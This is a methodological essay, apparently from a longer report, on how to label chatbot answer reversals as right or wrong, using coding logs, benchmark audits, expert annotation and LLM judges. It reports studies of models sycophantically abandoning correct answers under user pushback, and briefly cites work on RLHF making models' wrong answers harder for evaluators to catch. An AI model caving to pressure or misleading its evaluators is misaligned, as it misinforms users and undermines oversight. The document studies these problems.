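To rerun a dispute from SWE-chat, a researcher needs the project as it stood when the session began, the agent's edits in order, and the software the project depends on. The dataset includes the first two for many sessions. Baumann and colleagues start from the parent commit, the last saved version before the change, and reapply each recorded edit in sequence. A researcher can stop just before the objection to get the first version of the code, then continue through the agent's next turn to get the second.

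The reconstruction can go wrong if the developer was editing the same file at the same time. Only 47.7% of sessions map cleanly onto particular commits. The release also omits images, so when a user reports a failure with a screenshot, as in one of the dataset's examples, the researcher has only the accompanying text.

Checking an old reversal is easier than testing a new agent on an old session. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) point out in *SWE-WhatIf* that a recorded user reply may no longer make sense once a different agent acts differently, so they replace the user with a simulator. Checking a past reversal needs no simulator, because both versions of the code already exist. But one of their conditions still applies, which is that the work must be possible from the starting environment alone, without outside web pages or services.

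Few sessions meet conditions like these. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions, about 1%, into tasks that an agent can run. Of those tasks, 48 came from 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. They kept sessions in which the agent had changed code in a public, fairly mature project, and rejected those whose main result depended on private credentials, a deployment or a live service. They wanted high precision because they were building a benchmark, so a researcher who only needs to run two versions of a function could probably use more sessions. Even so, the usable sessions would be mostly self-contained work on established public code.

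### Why surviving code is not the same as correct code

SWE-chat offers something that looks like a cheaper label, which is whether the developer kept the agent's code. Baumann and colleagues define two measures:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent produced

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left when the agent finished

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines of code and then replaces 20 of them after a complaint. It has produced 120 lines, and 100 remain. If the developer deletes 30 of those before committing, 70 survive. Coding efficiency is 70 out of the 120 lines produced, or 58%, and the survival rate is 70 out of the 100 that remained, or 70%. Across the September release, coding efficiency is 59.4% and the survival rate is 65.4%.

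The first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, had a coding efficiency of 44.3%. It covered 205 repositories and had less than a third as many sessions as the September release. Claude Code was used in 85% of its sessions, compared with 68.8% in September. Better agents may explain part of the rise in efficiency, but so may the different mix of projects, users and agents. Any report of a SWE-chat figure should therefore identify the release.

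Judging reversals by which code survives is circular. When an agent replaces a function after an objection and the developer commits the result, the old lines count as discarded and the new ones as surviving, regardless of which version worked. Almost every reversal that a developer accepted would therefore look like an improvement.

Developers also keep code that has faults. In sessions where an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, coding efficiency was 65.0%, compared with 55.9% where people and agents both contributed. But the first group introduced more security problems, with 0.47 per 1,000 added lines against 0.15, as counted by Semgrep, a program that searches code for insecure patterns. A third of all Semgrep's findings came from a single rule about a configuration setting, so not all of them were serious bugs. Still, a higher survival rate can go with less safe code,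 perhaps because the developers checked it less.

Wu and colleagues graded the final code from 93 of their original sessions against a list of goals for each task, and 20 sessions fell below the pass mark. Some failed for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a goal that required the agent to answer a question. Others had real faults in the code, including one in which the agent repaired several parts of a program but left the main bug in place.

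The opposite error also occurs, because a developer may delete working code after a change of plan. If a user gives up on the agent's work entirely, nothing is committed and the session is not recorded in SWE-chat, so some of the worst outcomes are missing.

### How often professional tests are wrong

Two audits by OpenAI show how often tests written by a project's own maintainers fail as a standard, though they seem safer than survival. Both audits concern versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives a model a real bug report or feature request and grades its code with tests from the project.

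OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from a set of 500 that software engineers had already screened for bad tests. The auditors chose the problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, rather than choosing at random, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

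The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that only a particular implementation could pass. In one problem, the tests import a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before its code runs. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description didn't specify. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also check for two others.

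Tests that reject correct code make models fail, so a sample of problems that a model failed will contain an unusually high share of bad tests. The 59.4% figure therefore does not apply to the other 362 problems. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. The true proportion could be higher, because the audit did not check the problems o3 solved reliably for tests that pass wrong code.

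OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of all 731). A separate review of the same 286 tasks, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This estimate counts all 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so the true share would be higher if the filter missed any broken ones.

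This second audit also found tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents named it in 4.1%, the largest gap between the two reviews.

An overly strict test will produce a false progressive or regressive label if both versions of the code are right but only one uses the name the test expects. If one version is wrong and an overly lenient test passes both, the reversal will look like a change between two acceptable answers. An analyst can catch many strict tests by reading why the code failed, and can then remove any requirement the user never stated. Lenient tests are harder to catch because wrong code that passes produces no error message.

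Wu and colleagues concluded that fixed tests were not enough for their benchmark. They wrote a list of behavioural goals for each task before grading any new solution, then had a language model judge each goal by inspecting the code and running it. This method handles alternative solutions better, but it again relies on judgement, which computation was supposed to remove. Tests can be flawed, but so can answer keys written by experts, so it still makes sense to run code and to check the tests.

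### Whether checkable reversals resemble the rest

Several experiments suggest that chatbots respond to objections differently in mathematics and code than in history or medicine. If so, we could learn little about reversals in history or medicine even from perfect labels for mathematics and code.

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and showed it an argument for a wrong option. On average, the seven models abandoned between 20.9% (elementary mathematics) and 80.8% (moral disputes) of their correct answers, depending on the subject. In conversations simulated by Pulipaka and colleagues, eight models improperly gave in to the user in 30% of conversations about science and technology and 57% of those about family and friends. In both studies, models gave in less often on subjects that computation can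 check.

A medical study points the other way. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, gave ten models two sets of questions. The 1,000 clear-answer questions came from PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe and a research abstract supplies the evidence. The open questions were 897 case reports that called for a diagnosis. After each answer, another model wrote four rounds of pushback that rose from mild confusion to open distrust of AI. The table gives the percentage of answers that a model still held at the end, for five of the ten:

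| Model | Clear-answer questions | Open diagnostic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 | 17.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 38.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.5% | 16.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.3% | 4.7% |

Kim and colleagues state that all the models changed their answers more easily on questions with clear answers. Their figures support this for the eight Google and OpenAI models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its answer about equally often on both sets of questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept its answer more often on the clear ones. The format may explain part of the difference, because a move from "yes" to "maybe" counted as a change, while a new diagnosis counted only if it contradicted the earlier one. Still, the gap for GPT-5 is very large, and it is evidence against the idea that chatbots hold firm on questions with a definite answer.

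*Check My Work?* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on several school subjects and, unlike some other studies, found that user suggestions had a similar effect in almost all of them.

These results show how often models reverse their answers, which does not by itself determine the regressive share. Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only right answers, so the regressive share in their experiment was 100% for both mathematics and moral disputes.

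In the medical study, GPT-5 initially answered 70.9% of the clear-answer questions correctly, then changed 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. Per 1,000 answers, that is about 627 changes from a right answer and 199 from a wrong one, so roughly three quarters of its reversals were regressive. Kim and colleagues do not report the corresponding figures for the open diagnostic questions, so it is unclear whether the share differs there. The evidence is good reason to doubt that the checkable subset is typical, but it doesn't show whether that subset overstates or understates the regressive share.

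### Partial verification and reweighting

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem in diagnostic testing. A biopsy can establish whether a patient has a disease, but doctors order biopsies mainly for patients who have already tested positive on a cheaper test. In *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983), Colin Begg and Robert Greenes showed how this distorts estimates of the cheaper test's accuracy and how to correct them.

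Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A cheap test flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors biopsy all 170 patients who test positive but only 83 of the 830 who test negative, and find the disease in 2 of those 83. Among the 253 biopsied patients, 82 (32%) have the disease, compared with 10% of all patients. The test seems to catch 98% of cases (80 of 82), but it actually catches 80% (80 of 100).

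The correction applies the disease rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. Among the biopsied negatives, 2 in 83 had the disease, which implies 20 cases among all 830 negatives. Adding the 80 cases among the positives gives 100, so the test's true sensitivity is 80%. This works only if doctors choose which negative patients to biopsy without regard to other signs of the disease. If they pick patients who look ill, the disease is more common among the biopsied negatives than among the rest, and the correction overestimates the number of cases.

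Computation can provide trusted labels for only some of the reversals in a log, just as a biopsy confirms the diagnosis for only some patients. A reversal gets a trusted label when it concerns mathematics or code and the user described the problem fully. The analyst can correct for this selection with any feature known for every reversal, such as whether the user named an alternative answer.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 reversals and 150 of them are checkable. The counts below are invented:

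| The user's objection | All reversals | Checkable | Regressive among the checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named an alternative answer | 600 | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Named none | 400 | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 30 (20%) |

The regressive share in the checkable subset is 20%. It is 40% when the objection names an alternative and 10% when it doesn't. Objections that name an alternative make up only a third of the subset but 60% of the log, so weighting each rate by its group's size in the log gives 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%.

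Reweighting helps when the feature is related both to whether a reversal is checkable and to whether it is regressive. If the two rates in the last column were equal, the weights would have no effect. Reweighting also assumes that, among objections of the same kind, checkable and uncheckable reversals are regressive at the same rate. The analyst can't test this assumption with the checkable cases alone. It would be wrong if, say, people who object about mathematics tend to have worked out the answer themselves, while people who object about history rely on memory.

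Reweighting with the subject of the conversation as a second feature can adjust the proportions of the kinds of reversal in the checked subset, but it can't account for kinds that are missing from it. If a log has 200 reversals about medical advice and computation can settle none of them, the subset provides no rate of correct reversals to apply to that group.

Broad subject labels may also hide differences within a subject. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, models gave in to the user on 16.6% of questions about epidemiology and risk factors, but on 1.8% to 5.5% of questions in the other categories. The rate varied more between individual questions than between models. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found that failures by AI tutors clustered around a few misconceptions within each school subject. A small set of checked cases could easily miss or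 overrepresent such clusters.

### Bounds without assumptions

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still work out what the labels alone imply. In the example above, computation shows that 30 of the 1,000 reversals are regressive and 120 are not, but the other 850 could be either.

As with undecidable cases, the limits come from counting none or all of the 850 as regressive. That puts the share for the whole log between 3% (30 in 1,000) and 88% (880 in 1,000). With N reversals in total, R known to be regressive and U unchecked, the general formulas are:

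lowest possible share = R / N

highest possible share = (R + U) / N

The gap between the two is U / N, here 85 percentage points. A conventional 95% confidence interval around the subset's 20% would run from about 14% to 26%. That interval allows for chance in drawing 150 cases and would be appropriate if they were a random sample of the log, but the analyst chose the cases that a computer could settle. The range from 3% to 88% covers every way the remaining cases might differ, provided the 150 labels are right.

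Probably nobody would believe either extreme. Assuming that between 10% and 50% of the unchecked reversals are regressive narrows the share for the log to between 11.5% and 45.5%. But the limits of 10% and 50% are a judgement about conversations that computation did not check. Each additional label from mathematics or code narrows the original range by only a tenth of a percentage point. A random sample of the 850 unchecked reversals would help far more, but someone would have to label it by means other than computation.

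## Expert annotation

An expert in the subject can label many of the reversals that computation can't settle, such as one about the year a railway station opened. The label then takes the place of an answer key. How far it can be trusted depends on what the expert saw before choosing it and whether a second expert would have chosen the same one.

### A labelling protocol

By this stage the analyst has turned each reversal into a standalone question and two rival claims. In the invented station dispute, the question is when a named town's station opened, and the claims are 1874 and 1878. The steps below turn such a case into a label, and each guards against a particular error.

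1. Match the expert to the subject. The station should go to someone who studies railways, because a historian of another field may know no more about it than the user does. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, matched each problem they audited to a physicist who worked in its subfield.
2. Label blind. The expert sees Claim A and Claim B in random order, without the conversation. An expert who knew that the chatbot had apologised for 1874 might take the apology as evidence against that date.
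3. Allow sources, and give the date of the conversation. Looking things up prevents slips of memory. The date prevents the expert from marking an answer wrong because the facts changed later. Another chatbot is a poor source here, since it may repeat the error in question.
4. Offer five labels: A is right, B is right, neither is right, both are acceptable, or undecidable. If the form has only A and B, a guess looks the same as a finding. An expert who chooses "undecidable" should note what is missing.
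5. Ask for a reason and its source. If one expert cites the first goods train and another cites the first passenger train, they agree about the history and differ only over what the question means. Bare labels would hide that.
6. Ask for a confidence level, such as certain, probable or guess. The analyst can then check whether the regressive share changes after leaving out the guesses.
7. Collect two labels independently. The second expert sees the claims in the opposite order, and the two don't discuss the case until both have finished. A single label gives no sign of a careless mistake.
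8. Adjudicate disagreements. A third expert, also blind, reads both reasons, checks the sources and settles the case or marks it undecidable. Counting votes is quicker, but two guesses could then outvote a documented date. The third expert should also check a random sample of the cases on which the others agreed, because two people can make the same mistake.

The analyst looks up which claim came first only after the experts have chosen between them. The reversal was regressive if they chose the claim made before the objection, and progressive if they chose the later one.

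Hiding the conversation from experts can deprive them of details they need to judge an answer. For example, an expert may be unable to choose between two drug doses without the patient's age, which the user mentioned ten messages earlier. The analyst can record the expert's first label, supply the missing detail and ask again. Keeping both labels shows how much the extra context mattered.

### How often experts agree

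Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in GPQA, a 2024 benchmark, and tried to make them hard to answer with a web search. Other people then answered the questions without the key. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. Experts who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after adjusting for errors they recognised in retrospect.

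These figures measure agreement between a qualified person and whoever wrote the question. Before the adjustment, the two differed on about a third of the questions. The non-experts' score shows that access to sources can't always replace expertise, although most disputes in a log are probably easier to look up than questions written to be hard to answer by searching.

Many model evaluations use only the 198 questions in GPQA's Diamond subset. That subset can't show how often experts agree, because it includes only questions that both expert validators answered correctly.

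The physicians who graded responses for HealthBench, a medical dataset, had a different task. Each saw a conversation, a chatbot's response and one criterion, and marked whether the response met it. They graded against the criterion and not against a reference answer. HealthBench's makers put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 grades from 186 physicians and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. (The two results evidently use different measures, since a split on 22.5% of cases leaves 77.5% unanimous.)

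Of the three, *QUARCH* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on computer architecture (the design of processors and memory), comes closest to testing correctness. Eleven experts graded 925 free-form answers from ten models as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the researchers then counted partially correct answers as incorrect. On 84 answers, two experts still disagreed and a third had to decide, so the experts agreed on 90.92% of answers.

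An LLM judge in the same study compared each answer with a reference answer. The description of the human grading does not include reference answers, so it is unclear whether the experts had them too. If they did, they were partly agreeing on whether two texts matched, which is easier to judge than whether a claim is true.

Raw percentages also include agreement that chance would produce. The experts' final verdicts in QuArch were 504 correct and 421 incorrect. Two graders choosing at random in those proportions would agree about half the time, so kappa comes to roughly 0.82. In HealthBench, 77% of all grades were "met". Random grading at that rate would produce agreement about 65% of the time, and kappa comes to a little under 0.4. (Both values are rough, because they come from published totals and not from the paired grades.)

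Agreement of 90.92% does not establish that the matching labels are correct, because experts who learned from the same textbook, or who read an ambiguous question in the same way, do not err independently. If two graders did err independently and equally often, a disagreement rate of 9.08% would mean that each was wrong on about 4.8% of the answers and that both were wrong on only 0.2%. Two matching labels would then be almost as good as an answer key.

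### Errors in answer keys written by experts

Experts wrote the answer keys for several difficult benchmarks, and later audits found faults in a large share of them. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that the June correction, which followed a human review, revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the set. The rate of wrong answers may differ from 42%, because the fault in a problem can lie in its wording.

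Humanity's Last Exam, which collects questions from experts in many subjects, has been audited several times. Ansari and colleagues examined the 98 of its 202 text-only physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The physicists traced 86 of these failures to a faulty question or reference answer, 4 to a grader that had rejected a correct answer, and 8 to the model.

If the physicists were right, at least 43% of the 202 questions were faulty. They did not check the other 104, so they could not have found any question where the model and the key had the same wrong answer.

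A faulty question from another benchmark in the same audit shows how experts can agree without justification. It asked for the energy of a system of interacting spins to three decimal places but didn't specify which of two conventions to use for the spins, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. Two physicists who used the same convention out of habit would have agreed on a number that the question did not determine.

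Ansari and colleagues cite two earlier audits of Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a research organisation, concluded in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. A later project, HLE-Verified, reported that models' scores rose substantially after experts corrected the benchmark.

The physics audit is open to dispute because the physicists could see the reference solution and a model's response when they decided where the fault lay, and a fluent derivation could have swayed them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, equivalent to going from about 96 right answers out of 202 to about 91 out of the 116 questions that remained. The improvement therefore comes from removing questions, and its validity depends on whether those removals were justified.

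An auditor can also go wrong by reading a damaged text. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an objection to one proof that the auditors later withdrew. The software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, which was not in the manuscript. Exporting a chat log can damage formulas, tables and code indentation in the same way, so the analyst should check the two extracted claims against the original conversation before an expert sees them.

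Human review also missed errors in formal mathematics. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated theorems from 50 papers into a formal language by hand and reviewed the results. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, which the researchers checked and fixed. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true.

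These benchmarks and theorems are at or near the limits of expert ability, so an error rate of 42% is a poor guide to disputes over a museum's closing day. But everyday questions can have the same kinds of fault. "When did the station open?" also lacks a convention if goods and passenger trains started in different years, and two experts may choose the same year without noticing the other. The label "both are acceptable" helps only if experts look for a second reading, so the instructions should ask them to look for one.

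### How presentation can mislead a labeller

In a log, the two claims appear in a fixed order, surrounded by explanations and apologies. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested how order and style affect people who don't know the answer. Each of 369 participants read one debate in which two language models accused different suspects in a detective story. Participants then named the culprit, and were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

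This is weaker evidence of an order effect than it appears. The experiment used only four stories. The correct side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two, so the gap could have arisen because two of the stories were easier.

Even so, the numbers can illustrate how an order effect of that size would distort the labels in a log. Suppose a labeller judges 100 regressive and 100 progressive reversals, always seeing the chatbot's earlier claim first. The right claim comes first in the regressive reversals, so the labeller gets 63 of them right. It comes second in the progressive reversals, so the labeller gets 41 right and calls the other 59 regressive. The labeller therefore calls 122 of the 200 reversals regressive, or 61%, although the true share is 50%.

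With the claims in random order, the labeller would be right 52% of the time on both kinds of reversal, and the apparent share would be 50%. But this match is a coincidence of the example, because random order removes the tilt without making the labeller any better informed. If the true share were 20%, the same labeller would still report about 49%. Showing the claims to two experts in opposite orders has a further advantage, since a habit of choosing the first claim then produces a visible disagreement. (LLM judges can have order effects too.)

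The experiment provides better evidence about style. Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's speeches in each debate, making them longer, heavier in jargon, more fallacious or more reliant on first impressions. They did this for both correct and incorrect sides. On average, the changes moved participants 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers kept only debates in which the rewriting swayed at least one LLM judge, so ordinary chatbot prose may mislead people less.

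Some participants explained their choice, and those who pointed to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This suggests that written reasons can help an adjudicator decide which label to trust. It doesn't prove that asking for evidence improves judgement, because careful readers may be more likely to mention evidence anyway.

Models can also present answers misleadingly without being told to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training a model on human feedback made its wrong answers harder for evaluators to catch, though the models tested were older ones. The debate experiment does not retest this result, because Liu and colleagues instructed their models to use the misleading styles. Still, both studies are reasons to show an expert only the dates 1874 and 1878, without the paragraphs that defended them,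 and to treat approval from ordinary users, who read those paragraphs, with caution.

### Why agreement on sycophancy is not agreement on truth

Researchers sometimes ask annotators whether a reply was sycophantic instead of whether it was correct. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, ran a pilot in which three annotators labelled 48 interactions as sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate. Pairs of annotators agreed 86.1% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67. Alpha corrects for chance as kappa does, but it works with any number of annotators:

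alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The annotators disagreed on 13.9% of comparisons, so an alpha of 0.67 implies that they would have disagreed on about 42% by chance.

The annotators answered three questions about each interaction. Did the user express or imply a belief, preference or self-image? Did the reply move towards it? Did that make the reply less sound, for example by leaving out a needed correction? They classed a reply as sycophantic only if all three answers were yes.

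None of these questions requires the annotator to know whether the reply was true. If the user writes "you're wrong" and the chatbot changes its answer from 1874 to 1878, all three annotators can agree that it gave in without a reason, whichever year is right. The pilot also included six replies with factual errors that no user had prompted, and the rule classes these as not sycophantic.

Labels of this kind therefore come closer to measuring whether a reversal was warranted than whether it was correct, however well the annotators agree.

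The agreement between annotators may not carry over to real logs. Li and colleagues used synthetic interactions, and two of the three annotators had co-written the paper, so they knew the definitions unusually well. Li and colleagues present the pilot only as preliminary evidence that people can apply the rules.

### Finding out why experts disagree

When two experts choose different labels, the remedy depends on whether one of them was careless, the case lacks context, or experts in the field disagree about the question.

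To check for careless errors, the analyst can hide some repeated cases among the new ones and count how often each expert contradicts an earlier label. An expert who misread 1874 as 1847 will probably label the case differently a few weeks later. Comparing experts' overall habits is less informative. In HealthBench, consistent differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the grades of seven outlying physicians, the share of cases on which physicians disagreed fell by just 0.06 percentage points. A few unusually strict or lenient graders were therefore not the main problem, but carelessness could still be, since occasional slips by everyone would not show up as a difference between physicians.

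Supplying missing context can settle some disagreements between experts. Two physicians may differ over a dose because one assumed the patient was an adult and the other assumed a child, and knowing the patient's age would resolve this. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when a HealthBench conversation had missing context or ambiguous phrasing. For example, if physicians disagreed on 20% of the clear cases, they would disagree on about 39% of the unclear ones. But this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing context would leave most disagreements in place.

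On a contested question, two experts will still disagree after both have every detail. They may cite guidelines with different recommendations, and each may understand why the other disagrees. A vote would then record which school of thought had more members on the panel.

In HealthBench, genuine medical ambiguity did not raise the odds that physicians would disagree about a grade. They were grading whether a response met a criterion, and two physicians who prefer different treatments can still agree that a response mentions the uncertainty. The result therefore doesn't show that physicians agree about contested medicine.

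The cause of a disagreement between annotators also determines the final label. A careless label needs correcting. If context is missing and nobody can supply it, the case is undecidable. If both claims have respectable support among experts, the chatbot switched between two acceptable answers.

### Cost and privacy

Expert time is scarce as well as expensive. Prakash and colleagues call full expert grading intractable and use an LLM judge for most of their results. Ansari and colleagues could check only 56 of the 70 problems in one physics benchmark because they lacked people with the right expertise.

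Under the full protocol, two experts would need roughly 200 hours to label 300 reversals if each spent 20 minutes on every case. If they disagreed on 45 cases and a third expert spent half an hour on each, the total would be about 223 hours, or $22,300 at an assumed $100 an hour. If 25% of reversals were regressive, a random sample of 300 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 30%, before allowing for wrong labels.

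The analyst can save money by sending easy questions, such as a museum's closing day, to a careful generalist with access to sources. Using one expert per case would let the same budget cover more than twice as many reversals, because it removes second labels and disagreements to settle, but the analyst could not measure how often experts disagree. A compromise is to collect second labels for a random part of the sample. The analyst can also use the expert labels to calibrate a cheaper labeller.

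Sending real conversations to experts raises a privacy problem. People who agreed to share their chats for research may not expect a doctor or lawyer from their own town to read them. Software can remove names and phone numbers, but a rare diagnosis, an employer and a village may together identify someone. Blind labelling reduces this risk because the expert receives a rewritten question and two claims instead of the whole conversation. If the expert needs more context, the analyst can add only the relevant detail, such as an age range.

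Experts also need rules about how they use sources, because pasting a user's medical history into a search engine or another chatbot would disclose it to another company. An analyst may withhold the most sensitive conversations from experts, but the reversals in them remain in the denominator as unlabelled cases.

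## LLM judges

Expert labels for 300 reversals could cost more than $22,000, so an analyst with a large log may instead use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label another model's output. A judge is cheap enough to label every reversal. But like an expert, it has to determine the right answer, and a confident user may sway it, just as one swayed the chatbot. Its error rate depends partly on what the analyst shows it.

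### Four designs applied to one dispute

Suppose the station in the invented example opened in 1874. The chatbot gave that date, then switched to 1878 when the user wrote "That's wrong". The reversal is regressive, but the analyst doesn't know that. A language model could help in four ways:

| Design | What the model sees | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge | The whole conversation | The user's insistence and the chatbot's apology |
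| Blind judge | A rewritten question and the two claims | Gaps in its knowledge, and the order of the claims |
| Judge with tools | The same, plus web search or a program that runs code | Wrong, outdated or incomplete sources |
| Fresh re-answering | Only the rewritten question | A false belief that many models hold |

The transcript judge is the easiest to set up, because the analyst only has to paste in the conversation and ask whether the answer improved. The transcript may also contain useful details, such as an earlier remark that the user meant passenger trains. However, it also includes the chatbot's apology, which makes 1878 look like the correction of a mistake. Analysts still need this design to find out whether the reversal was warranted, since the judge has to see what evidence the user offered.

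A blind judge gets the same material as a blind expert. A short instruction could read:

> Someone asked this question in June 2023: "When did the railway station in [town] open?"
>
> Claim A: It opened in 1878.
>
> Claim B: It opened in 1874.
>
> Write down what you know that is relevant to the question. Then choose one label: A, B, neither, both acceptable, or cannot determine. Choose "cannot determine" if you would be guessing. Give the probability that your label is right.

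The instruction to the judge doesn't mention a chatbot, an objection or a correction. The analyst runs the instruction twice, swapping the order of the claims the second time, and records "cannot determine" if the judge favours a different date in each run.

A judge with tools gets this instruction and can also search the web or run code. It might find a county history that gives 1874, or a tourist page that copied the wrong year. The analyst should ask for the passage each verdict relies on so that a person can check it.

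In fresh re-answering, several models answer "When did the railway station in [town] open?" without seeing either claim. The analyst compares their answers with the chatbot's original answer, 1874, and its revised answer, 1878. If most answers are 1874, the reversal was probably regressive. If most are 1881, both claims may be wrong, which a judge choosing between two dates could easily overlook. Scattered answers suggest that the models lack reliable information about the date.

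### Why a reference answer makes grading easier

A judge with a reference answer doesn't need to know the subject, because it only has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), such a judge agreed with human labels on 98.0% of questions with one answer and 99.3% of questions with several. An older model can also do this well. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) used Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, as the judge and told it to ignore its own knowledge. The researchers disagreed with it on fewer than 6 of 100 answers.

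Long answers that call for interpretation are harder for LLM judges to grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that the grades a model gave on a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from the examiners' grades.

Without a reference, the judge has to work out the answer for itself. Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery (2024), in *JudgeBench*, tested this with pairs of responses to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, labelled for objective correctness. The benchmark has 350 pairs from GPT-4-class models and 270 from Claude 3-class models, according to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026). The responses in each pair look similar in quality, so a judge can't succeed by picking the longer or tidier one. Tan and colleagues found that many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o,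 did only slightly better than guessing. Reward models, which score a response instead of writing a verdict, reached 59% to 64% accuracy, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

Newer models do much better. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven recent models, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score between 66.9% and 93.5% on JudgeBench. Some of the improvement may come from JudgeBench questions appearing in training data, because the benchmark has been public since 2024. Its questions are also more like exam questions than a dispute about a local station.

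These scores are most relevant to old logs. JudgeBench's responses come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so a high score in 2026 shows that a new judge can often tell an old model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the original WildChat logs, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced three quarters of the conversations, and a 2026 judge may answer far more questions correctly than it did.

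A judge has no such advantage over a current chatbot, so the better comparison is GPT-4o in 2024, which barely beat chance when judging responses from models of its own generation. Reversals are similarly hard to judge, because the chatbot has given both answers and may be unable to identify the right one. A judge with much the same knowledge may also be unable to identify it.

A judge can also have high overall agreement with human labels while missing the errors that matter. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested a judge on 105 responses from five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The judge labeled every response as containing a faithful description, which matched the researchers' labels for 102 responses but missed all three that they considered inaccurate. Its agreement was 97%, but its sensitivity to inaccurate responses and its kappa were both zero.

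Three cases are too few to measure a judge's sensitivity well. The analyst needs a sample with enough regressive reversals to show how many the judge misses.

### How a user's objection can sway a model

Models evaluate an argument differently depending on whether it comes from a user. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) collected eight models' answers to multiple-choice questions from five datasets. They paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model, so that the original was right in about half of the pairs.

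They then presented the conflicting answer, with its full reasoning, in two ways. In one, it arrived as a user's follow-up message. In the other, the model saw both answers at once and chose the more accurate. The table shows how often five of the models abandoned an original answer that was right:

| Model | Follow-up from a user | Both answers side by side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
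| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |

All of the eight models except GPT-4o mini were more likely to accept the conflicting answer when it came as a follow-up. All eight are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

The side-by-side format improved accuracy less than these figures suggest, because models also became less willing to drop wrong answers. If models kept their original answer whenever they rejected the challenge, the averages put their final accuracy at about 62% when they saw both answers together and 61% after a follow-up, so the format mainly changed which kind of error they made.

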